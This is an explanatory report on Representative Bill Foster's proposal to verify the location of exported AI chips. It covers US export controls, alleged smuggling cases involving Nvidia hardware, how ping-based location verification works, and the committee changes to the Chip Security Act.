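# Representative Bill Foster on tracking and licensing AI chips

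## Who Bill Foster is and why exported AI chips are hard to trace

Bill Foster, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives from Illinois, wants chipmakers to build part of the enforcement of American export law into their products. He thinks an advanced AI chip should be able to show where it is and, later, that it has permission to run. He described both aims in a May 2025 interview for Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025). He thought location checks were close to ready, since much of the technology is already in chips from Nvidia, the leading supplier. Preventing unlicensed chips from starting up is a harder engineering problem, and he wanted detailed talks with manufacturers about how to do it.

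Foster earned a doctorate in physics at Harvard in 1983 and spent 22 years at Fermilab, the Energy Department's particle physics laboratory in Illinois, where he worked on detectors and accelerators. He also designed several computer chips. He won a House seat in a special election in March 2008, lost it in 2010, and has served again since January 2013. He sits on the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology. This experience makes him a better judge than most politicians of what a chip can do, but for information about smuggling he has relied on reports, some of which, he told Reuters, were not public.

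### What the United States restricts, and why

An AI chip is a processor that performs a huge number of calculations at once, which suits it to training and running AI models. Nvidia, a Californian company, began by making graphics chips for PC games and turned to AI after researchers found that the same hardware suited their work, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). Only a few companies can manufacture such chips, and demand has exceeded supply. The relevant chips here are Nvidia's H100 and H200 and its more advanced Blackwell generation.

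Export controls forbid the sale of listed goods to certain countries and buyers, or require a licence for it. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces them, and has applied them to advanced AI chips bound for China since October 2022. The official reason, in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), is that China would use the technology to modernise its military in ways that threaten the United States and its allies. Supporters of the controls also want to keep the American lead in AI. In a January 2026 letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, members of Congress cited a projection that China will not produce a chip with the processing power of Nvidia's H200 until 2028 (Office of Rep. Amo, 2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagrees about how far the restrictions should reach, and argues that American companies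 should be free to compete abroad with older generations of chip where the government permits it (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026).

In late 2023 BIS began to require a licence for AI chip sales to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the company takes delivery elsewhere. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration added a worldwide licensing scheme, the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration declined to enforce. Exporters could easily misread that decision as suspending the other export rules too, and in May 2026 BIS issued guidance saying that the 2023 requirement still applied. *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, summarises the guidance.

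Meanwhile the administration had loosened the terms for China itself. President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with a quarter of the proceeds going to the US government. The following month, BIS said in *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) that it would review applications for the H200 and similar chips case by case. Under the Federal Register text, an exporter must certify that American buyers have enough supply, that the recipient has shown sufficient security procedures, and that an independent laboratory in the United States has tested the chip's performance. The looser terms did not cover Blackwell chips.

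Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the latest change, which took effect on 19 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil. BIS chose these countries because of the risk of diversion, which is the movement of a legally exported chip to a place or user that the approval did not cover. Sales to buyers with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the exporter reports them.

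The same rule also covers rented computing power. A Chinese company that could not buy a restricted chip could still pay to use one over the internet, for example in a Malaysian data centre. Exporters now need a licence if they know that their chips will go into a data centre that supplies more than a set amount of computing power to companies from China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of raw calculating capacity, and operators must add up the capacity of data centres that work together. The requirement also covers later resales, and applies if an operator takes on Chinese customers long after the original export. Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. BIS says the requirement is meant to stop companies from getting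 round existing restrictions through third countries.

### What BIS can and cannot see

The remote-access control depends on what an exporter knows at the time of the sale, and exporters often know little. Nvidia sells chips to computer makers, which build them into servers. The servers go to data centres and cloud companies, which rent out time on them to customers. BIS learns about this chain when somebody applies for a licence. Before November 2026, a seller could ship to a nominally Singaporean company without applying for one.

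BIS has even less information about a server once it is abroad. Tim Fist, a former engineer at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told Reuters that the bureau has no idea which overseas chips it should investigate first. Nvidia had said publicly that it could not track its products after sale. Fist argued that a location check of the kind Foster proposed would help even if it identified only the country, because officials could set aside the chips that are probably in the right place and look into the rest.

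BIS can send inspectors, but they need to know where to look and need some local cooperation. According to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026), Singapore says it does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, although it does act against fraud. Even an inspector who finds every server in its rack learns very little about who is using it, because a customer in China can remotely use all of a chip's computing capacity while the chip stays where its exporter said it would be.

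### The evidence of smuggling

Nobody has a reliable count of the chips that have been diverted. The Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand were smuggled to China in 2024. The top of that range is at least twenty times the bottom, so the estimate supports the claim that smuggling is substantial but gives only a rough idea of its scale.

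Firmer evidence came on 8 December 2025, when the Justice Department announced that it had shut down a network that exported at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. The members of Congress who wrote to Lutnick pointed out that President Trump approved H200 sales to China within hours of the announcement. The $160 million covers only one network, so it shouldn't be scaled up into a national total. But the case is strong evidence of organised smuggling, which Huang did not publicly acknowledge for another year.

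The Megaspeed case involves far more money, and its facts are much less certain. Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, acquires Nvidia systems and sells access to their computing power. Its business filings show assets rising from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, and revenue from zero to $294 million. Reuters reviewed internal records of 110 contract approvals from 2024 and 2025. They include $13.3 billion in contracts for Nvidia hardware subject to US export controls, according to AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026), whose headline gives the amount in Singapore dollars.

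Some of the largest entries involve Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. One is a $1.52 billion order for 440 Blackwell systems, and another is a $2.12 billion refundable deposit for 615 systems. Both come to about $3.45 million per system. Both entries amended an agreement to supply computing power from data centres outside China. The records do not show hardware reaching China, identify the end users, or establish whether Chinese firms logged in remotely.

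Even if they did, it is unclear whether anyone broke the law, because the earlier rules did not fully cover renting. In its November 2026 rule, BIS made claims about the legal status of past rentals that Morrison Foerster considers open to dispute.

Megaspeed's history has also raised suspicions. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, describes its early months, drawing on New York Times reporting. In November 2023, three weeks after BIS closed off sales to companies with headquarters in China, ownership of Megaspeed passed from a holding company of Alice Huang, its former head, to a newly formed Singapore firm. Four days later Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider. It had no customers and no experience of running data centres, and it ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations,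 treats these facts as warning signs of a Chinese shell company, and says Nvidia may have ignored them. They are odd for a company that went on to receive billions of dollars' worth of chips, but they do not show where any of those chips went.

US officials have made allegations that go beyond the documents. They suspect that Megaspeed diverted chips to China, and they say that Alice Huang, who is not related to Jensen Huang, had contact with a Chinese spy agency. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in late 2024 and later passed it to the Justice Department. Singapore's police have been separately investigating possible breaches of domestic law. On 23 November 2026 the US government blacklisted both Megaspeed and Apex over possible diversion.

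Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It said in December 2025 that BIS, a Malaysian ministry and Nvidia had conducted six months of inspections and reviews and found no evidence of illicit transfers. The company still stood by that statement in 2026, according to China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026). Alibaba disputes the blacklisting of Apex. China calls the accusations groundless, and Reuters could not verify Alice Huang's alleged links to the Chinese government.

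### What Huang told the Senate

Jensen Huang's undisclosed relationship with Alice Huang turned an export investigation into a national scandal. He resigned in November 2026, returned 11 days later, and testified before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. The chairman, Tim Scott, opened with concerns about smuggling, intermediaries in third countries and remote access (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

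Huang told the senators that he now believed, "regretfully", that smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips inside. He had long denied it, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He said the smuggling happened after Nvidia had sold its chips to computer makers, and that he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them. A Justice Department official said the same day that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

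He gave a rough chronology of the Megaspeed case. He said he learned in 2024 that the US government was investigating the company. Nvidia later found that Megaspeed did not want it to look into some of the chips at Megaspeed's data centres, and put the company on a "no-sell" list in June 2025. This account is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's statement, weeks before the hearing, that investigators had "debunked" the diversion claims in 2025.

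The no-sell list also did not stop Megaspeed from receiving chips from other Nvidia customers, according to McGuire, who names Aivres as a possible source. Aivres is a Californian server maker with ownership ties to Inspur, a Chinese company that the US government blacklisted in 2023. Suppliers do not need a licence to sell to Aivres, because the controls do not prohibit sales to Chinese firms inside the United States. Nvidia says it is completing its checks on Aivres and does not plan to sell to it.

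Senators repeatedly asked Huang how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, but he did not give a number, and McGuire calls his answers evasive. McGuire thinks the hearings most needed to establish how many chips ended up in China or with Chinese shell companies, and that number remains unknown. Huang also could not describe Megaspeed's affiliates, and said that Nvidia was learning about them from media reports. Two days earlier, House committees had questioned him in closed session for more than 11 hours. They counted 138 uses of "I do not recall" and 122 of "I don't know", according to PBS News' *Nvidia CEO Huang said he did not know or could not recall* (2026).

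Huang had good reasons to be cautious as a witness, so the count proves little by itself. Gioino (2026) reports in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* that lawmakers of both parties now want to see what the government told Nvidia about Megaspeed. Lutnick is due before the Senate committee on 17 December. But Huang probably doesn't know some of what he was asked. When Senator Andy Kim asked about companies that rent out computing power, Huang answered that their users are "not my customers", and that knowing who they are is a problem for the whole world.

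Huang told the committee that Nvidia had developed and deployed a technology called Fleet Intelligence, which is meant to help verify the identity and location of chips beyond the company's immediate customers. He added that some customers or countries might not accept it.

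## Foster's proposal to check where a chip is

In May 2025 Foster told Reuters that he would soon introduce a bill giving the Commerce Department six months to write rules on tracking exported AI chips and keeping unlicensed ones from booting. "This is not an imaginary future problem," he said of smuggling. He warned that Americans would at some point discover the Chinese military designing weapons on large arrays of such chips.

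Foster described the mechanism that month on S&P Global's MediaTalk podcast. Reynolds (2025) writes in *An Illinois Lawmaker's Plan to Block Global Chip Smuggling* that, under the proposal, data centres would use cryptographic challenges to confirm that a chip was present, relying on technology already in the chips.

Independent experts interviewed by Reuters agreed with Foster that the technology exists. Two people with direct knowledge of Google's operations also said that the company tracks the location of AI chips across its data centres. This is a limited precedent for an export check, which has to work on chips whose owner may want it to fail. Google controls both the chips and the buildings, so it has little reason to expect the operator of a data centre to deceive it.

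### How the timing works

Foster had in mind a ping-based location check, which times a chip's reply to a trusted server to work out the farthest the chip could be from that server. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, compared methods of checking location and favoured timing. Timing is much less precise than GPS but much harder to falsify.

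A later technical outline with the same title, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, draws on interviews with seven academics to describe the steps. The manufacturer gives each chip an identity by storing a secret key in the hardware and issuing a certificate that lets others recognise the key's signature. A server at a known location then sends the chip a random number that the server has never used before. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back, and the server records how long the exchange took. ASF and GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls* describes the same signing step, though GeoComply sells location checks and has a commercial interest in the idea.

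The number has to be fresh so that nobody can prepare the answer in advance. The key is also necessary, because a computer closer to the server does not have it and so cannot answer on the chip's behalf.

The response time sets a maximum distance between the server and the chip. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond and have to go there and back, so each millisecond of total delay allows for at most 100 km. If a server in Singapore receives a valid reply within 8 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 800 km away. Hainan, China's southernmost province, is roughly 2,000 km from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 20 milliseconds, even if the cable were perfectly straight and the chip signed instantly. The chip is therefore not in China.

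A slow reply proves very little about where a chip is. If the answer takes 30 milliseconds, the chip could be anywhere within 3,000 km of the server, including Hainan or the building next door. Network congestion may have slowed the reply, or the owner may have added the delay deliberately. But nobody can remove the time the signal needs to cover the distance. A virtual private network, which sends traffic through an extra computer, therefore doesn't help a smuggler, because the detour makes the chip look further away.

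The check can show that a chip is not in a particular place. In June 2025, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) recommended that chip designers add software that lets an owner prove a chip is not in China.

A working system would use several servers. Each server's measurements place the chip within a circle around that server, so the chip has to be where the circles overlap. The outline suggests taking about 20 measurements per server and keeping only the fastest, since network traffic can slow a signal but not speed it up.

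The fastest reply usually takes longer than the physical minimum, because cables bend and equipment along the route adds time. A chip 300 km away might take 8 milliseconds to answer. The servers can correct for this by pinging one another, since they know the distances between them and can work out how far a signal typically gets in a given time. The outline would set the limit so that about 95% of these measurements fall within it. This makes the circles smaller and more useful, but a limit based on typical traffic will sometimes put a chip in the wrong place even when its owner has followed the rules, while one based on the speed of light in fibre is almost never wrong. The outline therefore recommends repeating the check over hours or days and flagging a chip only if the suspicious readings persist.

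### How much the answer is worth

The published accuracy is good enough to tell most countries apart. The outline cites research with a median error below 100 km in Europe, using 80 servers, and similar precision in the United States with 450. Both places have dense networks. In countries with less developed infrastructure, internet providers sometimes route domestic traffic through another country, which distorts the timing. Much of the diversion risk is in Southeast Asia, where accuracy may be lower than in Europe.

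An error of 100 km hardly matters when telling Malaysia from China, but it is far too large for telling Singapore from the Malaysian state of Johor, just across a narrow strait. Under the outline, there would be many more servers near the borders of restricted countries, for example between Taiwan and China.

The method also relies on the key staying secret. A smuggler has physical access to the chip, and Tee and Happel point out in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with such access could potentially extract its key. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the kind of chip Nvidia sells for AI.) They propose recognising each chip by small peculiarities of its hardware instead. Their prototype re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests.

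A chip that doesn't reply may be in a crate, behind a firewall, broken, or smuggled into China. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* notes that timing checks reveal little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, which is when a smuggler can most easily redirect them. Firewalls block the pings used in these checks by default, so even honest owners would have to change their network settings. The outline suggests a registry of owners and expected locations, with a duty to report resales and retirements, so that an unexplained silence would stand out.

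Some critics think location is the wrong thing to measure. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore, which could be running cloud services for an American company or training models for an intermediary with ties to China. The critics are right that a ping-based check reveals no more about remote users than a physical inspection does. The outline does not cover remote use, which it leaves to other controls.

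But none of this defeats Tim Fist's argument that BIS needs some way to decide which chips to investigate first. If, hypothetically, an exporter had 100,000 chips abroad and 90,000 of them returned fast replies from the right region, inspectors could start with the other 10,000, although most of these would probably have innocent explanations. The check can be useful in this way without catching every smuggler, as long as most chips that haven't been smuggled reply quickly. Otherwise, inspectors would have nearly as many suspect chips as they had chips to begin with. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* similarly argues that even an imperfect check would give BIS an early signal.

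### What CSET found

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published the most thorough assessment so far, *Tracking AI Chips*, in September 2026. In it, Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen judged five kinds of method: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software, and geolocation, which includes GPS and timing. They asked whether each method was accurate and secure, whether an inspector could repeat it, and whether others could verify the result. Only physical inspections and ping-based checks passed.

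The team then compared ping-based checks with inspections on cost. Feldgoise told Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, that they had simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and that inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar in any of them. This is a strong result because it doesn't depend on a single estimate of smuggling, and nobody knows how much smuggling there is. Feldgoise compares smuggling to an iceberg whose hidden part could be 50% or 90% of the whole. But the comparison doesn't show whether ping-based checks are worth their price.

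CSET concludes that location verification is possible at a "feasible but non-trivial cost". It would generate leads for investigators and force smugglers to spend money getting around it. Feldgoise says it is unknowable how much smuggling this would deter. CSET also thinks the method has significant shortcomings, which reduce its net value and have received too little attention.

The 2024 IAPS paper was more optimistic, calling a software-only scheme "relatively cheap" and estimating that it would cost under $1 million to set up and run for several years. Part of the gap probably comes from what each estimate includes. CSET wants a single body to know where each chip is supposed to be, even after several resales, and inspectors to follow up leads, so servers are a small part of such a system.

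CSET recommends that BIS first let companies use any method that meets the four criteria. After a trial period, BIS could require the best one or leave the choice open. CSET also recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. These recommendations fit Foster's plan for rules within six months if the first rules leave room for experiment. They give less support to the view that the only remaining work is to switch the feature on.

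### Whether Nvidia can do it

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the Chip Security Act, the bill that would require location checks. SIA (2026) said it could not support blanket mandates for "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms". Its chief executive, John Neuffer, added that complex and unproven security features could damage trust in American chips.

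The weakest part of that objection is "potentially infeasible", at least for ping-based checks. The IAPS paper considered a software-only solution feasible in the near future. The Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by a group that campaigns for it, says that a software update would be enough and that working prototypes already run on Nvidia's H100 chips. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* also reports a demonstration on the H100.

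The objection that the system is untested is harder to dismiss. A prototype shows that an H100 can answer a challenge and that a server can time the reply. It does not show how many chips in permitted locations would wrongly fail the check across thousands of data centres, or how the system would withstand well-funded attempts to defeat it. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress’ Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that geolocation can be brittle and that nobody has tried it at scale. Trade associations want validation "at a global deployment scale" before the law applies. The Center for AI Safety answers that this is a catch-22, since the industry opposes deployment and then cites the lack of deployment as a reason for doubt. That answer has some merit, and CSET's trial period would be one way to resolve the problem.

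Nvidia's private view may differ from the association's public one. Foster told MIT Technology Review in an interview published on 12 November 2026 that Nvidia representatives had privately said the company could implement the bill's measures. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that their reaction when technical safeguards came up was "yeah, of course we can do this". Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) quotes him acknowledging that "They never put anything in writing". Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's requests for comment.

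The remaining evidence is Foster's recollection of a private conversation, which helps a bill he supports. Still, Foster has designed chips himself and is unlikely to have misunderstood a technical answer, and his account fits the published research. The larger problem is that a company representative can say "of course" about timing a reply without promising that the result would hold up against a determined smuggler, or that Nvidia could have the check running everywhere by a given date. Foster's account and the association's word "untested" could therefore both be true.

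The Center for AI Safety says that Nvidia has already called software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop". A public statement to that effect would settle much of the argument, but MIT Technology Review reported that Nvidia had not publicly confirmed that the technology existed, and that the private acknowledgment went beyond anything the company had said openly. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, so the quotation is best treated as unconfirmed. Even if it is accurate, it means only that Nvidia could build the technology, whereas Foster originally claimed that much of it was already there.

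### Nvidia's own tool

Foster told the magazine that he had not asked Nvidia's representatives why the company wasn't adopting such tools voluntarily. Nvidia partly adopted them eighteen days after the interview appeared. On 30 November 2026, the day before Huang's closed session with House committees, it announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. *Nvidia adds GPU tracking and a compliance chief before Huang faces Congress* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that describes the wider package as a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls.

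Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025 to let customers monitor their chips across several data centres. It confirmed to Reuters that the software could show which country a chip was in, but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, describes a free, open-source service that displays a customer's chips around the world, monitors their health, and checks their integrity cryptographically. Nvidia now also says customers can use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the service uses data from the servers and communication delays. If so, it is similar to the ping-based check.

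Fleet Intelligence monitors more than 100,000 GPUs in data centres, so it is hard to call location checks wholly untested. However, its customers so far were presumably not trying to deceive it. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took over 450,000 advanced AI chips to China in 2024 and 2025, more than four times as many as the software now monitors.

Some buyers will readily accept the requirement if it helps them get chips. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company with a base in Malaysia, told Martin that his firm would adopt the software if promising to do so helped its customers get approval.

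Nvidia's check differs from one run by or for the government mainly in who is in charge. Under CSET's proposal, a certified third party would operate the servers and a single body would know where every chip was meant to be. Under Nvidia's policy, the customer uses Nvidia's software to vouch for its own chips, and BIS sees the records when it conducts an audit. Nvidia decides which customers have to take part, and it makes money from selling to them. It can also change the policy at any time, which it could not do with a legal requirement.

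Industry opponents of a mandate see this as an advantage. DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* argues that companies can have valid commercial reasons to verify locations, but that a government mandate would make foreign buyers suspect that the US is gaining more control over the technology. That distinction may not reassure many buyers now that Nvidia is offering the tool for BIS audits.

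Nvidia's requirement is also only as effective as Nvidia's leverage over the buyer. Megaspeed, the kind of customer the requirement is aimed at, kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers after Nvidia put it on the no-sell list. McGuire thinks the hearings show a massive compliance failure at Nvidia and the danger of leaving private companies to enforce export controls.

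## The Chip Security Act and Foster's part in it

The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department, rather than Nvidia, decide which exported chips need checking and how. Bill Huizenga, a Republican from Michigan, introduced it as H.R. 3447 on 15 May 2025, though some press reports treat it as Foster's bill. Newsroom America calls it "his Chip Security Act". The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) lists seven original cosponsors, with Foster first. Counting Huizenga, that makes four Republicans and four Democrats. Tom Cotton, a Republican from Arkansas, leads the Senate version, S. 1705. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, lists Foster as co-lead, which here means the main Democratic sponsor.

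Foster had a large part in the idea. The six-month timetable he had described to Reuters earlier that month matches the 180-day deadline for location checks in Huizenga's text. In the sponsors' announcement, *Krishnamoorthi, Foster, Huizenga, Moolenaar Introduce Bill to Stop Smuggling* (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2025), Foster said he was proud to lead the effort. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, singled out Foster's expertise. Foster probably shaped the technical side of the bill, but it is not clear who drafted which clause.

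### What the committee changed

The House Foreign Affairs Committee, on which Foster does not sit, approved the bill by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026), published that day, described a voice vote. A week earlier, prosecutors had indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, which made the bill seem more urgent. The committee's chairman, Brian Mast, said in its *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) that the country needed confidence that its chips would not end up with the Chinese military.

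The committee approved a substitute, which replaces the bill's entire original text. The table compares the *Chip Security Act* as Huizenga introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives with the passages of the substitute that Rehman (2026) quotes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. Deadlines run from the day the Act becomes law unless the table gives another starting point.

| | As introduced, May 2025 | Committee substitute, March 2026 |
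|---|---|---|
| Basic requirement | Exported chips must carry mechanisms that verify their location | Exported chips must have a mechanism that reliably shows whether they have gone illegally to a "destination of concern" |
| Deadline | 180 days | One year |
| What an exporter or other responsible party must report to BIS | Credible information that a chip is in the wrong place, has the wrong user or has suffered tampering | Any failure of the mechanism to confirm that a chip has not gone to a destination of concern, including evidence of tampering |
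| Deadline for the reporting rule | 180 days | One year |
| Study of further mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years |
| After the study | Commerce must require any mechanisms it finds appropriate, within two years of finishing the study | Commerce may require them, within the same two years |
| Record of every chip's location and user | Optional | Optional |

The most important change for Foster's proposal is to the basic requirement. Both texts define a "chip security mechanism" broadly, as a security feature in software, firmware or hardware, or a physical security measure. The original required the mechanism Commerce chose to verify location. The substitute drops that condition and lists acceptable mechanisms, beginning with periodic audits or inventories where the chips should be. Rehman counts about four options, including a ping-based location check, and notes that any one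 is enough and that Commerce decides which.

The July 2025 *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) already contained such a list. Besides audits and pings, it allowed an American company to certify periodically that all its chips were accounted for, if Commerce was satisfied that the company kept them under continuous and secure control. It also allowed other methods that Commerce trusted. But it still required the mechanisms to "implement location verification", a phrase that was dropped at some point in the next eight months.

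Under the committee's text, Commerce could meet its obligation by having auditors count servers, without timing replies from chips. This flexibility is defensible. CSET also wanted companies to have a choice at first, but only among methods that passed its test, and it did not examine self-certification by companies. Commerce would need to require strong evidence behind each certificate, because self-certification would be the cheapest option and otherwise also the easiest to abuse.

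#### Which chips the Act covers

The original bill identifies chips by their export classification numbers, mainly 3A090 for advanced chips and 4A090 for computers that contain them. It also covers related entries and any numbers that replace them. BIS already uses these numbers for export controls, so Congress would not have to amend the law for each new generation of chip.

Later drafts narrow the coverage to data centres. The July 2025 draft allowed Commerce to limit the Act to products marketed for AI data centres. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), a revision that Huizenga submitted on 28 June 2026, requires Commerce to limit coverage to products designed or marketed for data centres. It also excludes central processing units and chips that mainly route network traffic. These limits would spare sellers of powerful graphics cards for home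 computers, but would not exempt the H200 or Blackwell systems at the centre of the smuggling cases.

#### What companies would have to report

The committee's reporting rule is stricter than the original in one respect. Huizenga's first text required a report only from a holder of a licence or other authorisation who had obtained credible information about a problem, so an exporter that made no effort to find out where its chips went would have had little to report. Under the substitute, a chip that cannot pass its check is itself a reason to notify BIS, once the people responsible have had reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism. This matters for a ping-based check because a smuggled chip is more likely to stop responding than to reply from China.

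The substitute is weaker on diversion within a permitted country. Suppose an approved buyer in Kuala Lumpur transfers a server to an unapproved company across town. The original bill would have required the exporter to report the transfer after learning of it, because the server had the wrong user. Under the substitute, the server could still comply because it has not gone to a destination of concern. Huizenga's June revision defines those destinations as countries under a US arms embargo, which include China, and any others that Commerce adds. The revision also makes the reporting duty optional, providing that the final rule "may include" one.

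#### The study of stronger mechanisms

Foster had also wanted a start-up lock. The closest the original bill came was a study of further mechanisms, in which Commerce was to examine ways to change how illicitly acquired chips function, as well as "workload verification", which means checking what kind of computation a chip is doing. Workload verification might have helped with the remote users whom a location check cannot detect. The July 2025 draft and the June 2026 revision both omit these two topics but keep a general instruction to study other ways of preventing misuse.

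Both versions also state that the Act does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch, which would let someone disable a chip remotely, or geofencing, which would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area. The Act does not direct Commerce to require physical changes to hardware for location checks either. The wording does not ban these features, but it would make it hard for Commerce to argue that Congress had asked for them.

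### Cost and trust

A mandate would mean more expense and work for exporters, who would have to install or arrange a mechanism, track resales, and find out why particular chips had failed their checks. The list of options partly addresses this concern, because a large American cloud company could certify the chips in its own buildings instead of putting new software on each one. The June revision would also let Commerce apply different mechanisms to different regions and companies. For instance, it could require pings from a new cloud company in Malaysia and accept certificates from an established American one in Germany.

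Choosing the least burdensome method for each company could still be an expensive way to catch smugglers, given CSET's findings on the cost of inspections. If companies prefer audits because they dislike tracking software, somebody will have to pay for many visits to compliant data centres. The cost objection is now weaker for Nvidia, which already requires overseas neoclouds to install Fleet Intelligence, but other chip designers might have more left to build.

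The June revision makes a further concession on cost by letting Commerce waive any of the requirements. Commerce would have to find that they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness, that they were inconsistent with national security, and that its existing powers could not deal with the problem of foreign chips outside the rules. It would also have to give Congress at least 30 days' notice, with a detailed quantitative analysis. These conditions make a casual waiver difficult, but Commerce would judge whether it had met them.

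Critics also worry about foreign customers. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law argues that location checks would add vulnerabilities to the systems that run on American chips, including allied countries' systems. But according to an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, a timing check can confirm a chip's location without sending any additional data, and the bill only requires companies to detect and report possible diversions.

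The reply is stronger on privacy than on security. A timing check does reveal very little about a customer's work, but any software that answers outside messages gives attackers one more thing to probe, however little data it sends. The article also leaves out that every version of the bill, including the first, lets Commerce keep a record of where each chip is and who is using it. A foreign bank or ministry might reasonably worry more about that record than about the timing check.

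The sponsors hoped to offer such customers something in return. The opening section of the original bill suggests that better security could allow more flexible export controls and larger shipments to partner countries. Commerce would have to include any recommendations for looser rules in its reports to Congress, but it would not have to act on them. Foreign buyers would therefore be accepting the checks without any guarantee of a later benefit.

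### Too slow and too predictable

Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, criticizes the bill as too lenient. The committee's text calls for "periodic" audits, but Rehman thinks they should be random or at very short notice, as some nuclear inspections are, so that those being inspected cannot move incriminating objects beforehand.

The comparison with nuclear inspections is imperfect. An inspector looking for smuggled chips is checking whether any are missing, and a company that has already sent its servers to China cannot easily bring them back for an inspection. With enough warning, though, it could borrow servers from another site or set up convincing replicas. Checking serial numbers and making the chips answer a cryptographic challenge would make this harder. So would surprise visits, which the word "periodic" does not prevent Commerce from making. Rehman's criticism is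 therefore a good argument about how Commerce should write the rules, but a weaker one against the bill.

Rehman's other main complaint is that the committee's version is slower. If the president signed the Act in December 2026, the original would have required basic checks by June 2027, while the committee's version allows until December 2027. Commerce could also take two years to study stronger mechanisms and another two to require any, which runs to December 2030, and it could decide to require none. The original would have given Commerce until December 2029 and obliged it to require any mechanisms it had found appropriate.

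Rehman assumes that industry pressure, mainly from the Semiconductor Industry Association, caused the delay. The one-year deadline was already in the July 2025 draft, eight months before the association publicly stated its opposition, so that statement cannot have caused it, though earlier lobbying might have. The extra time may also be justified, because a rule written in six months for a system untested at scale might have produced many false alarms. The deadlines are upper limits, so Commerce could move faster where it already has a workable method.

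The case for making the register compulsory is stronger. Rehman wants it to be compulsory because the records would help with current enforcement and perhaps, later, with verifying an international treaty. CSET also wants a register. Without one, Commerce can learn that a chip is in Malaysia but not whether it belongs there. The register clause was optional from the start, and the committee did not weaken it.

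### Into the defence bill

Few bills of this kind pass Congress on their own, so the sponsors have tried to attach the Act to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the defence policy bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Huizenga drafted a House amendment, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*, for this purpose in August 2025, but the Act did not become law that year. His June 2026 revision was a second attempt, for the fiscal year 2027 NDAA.

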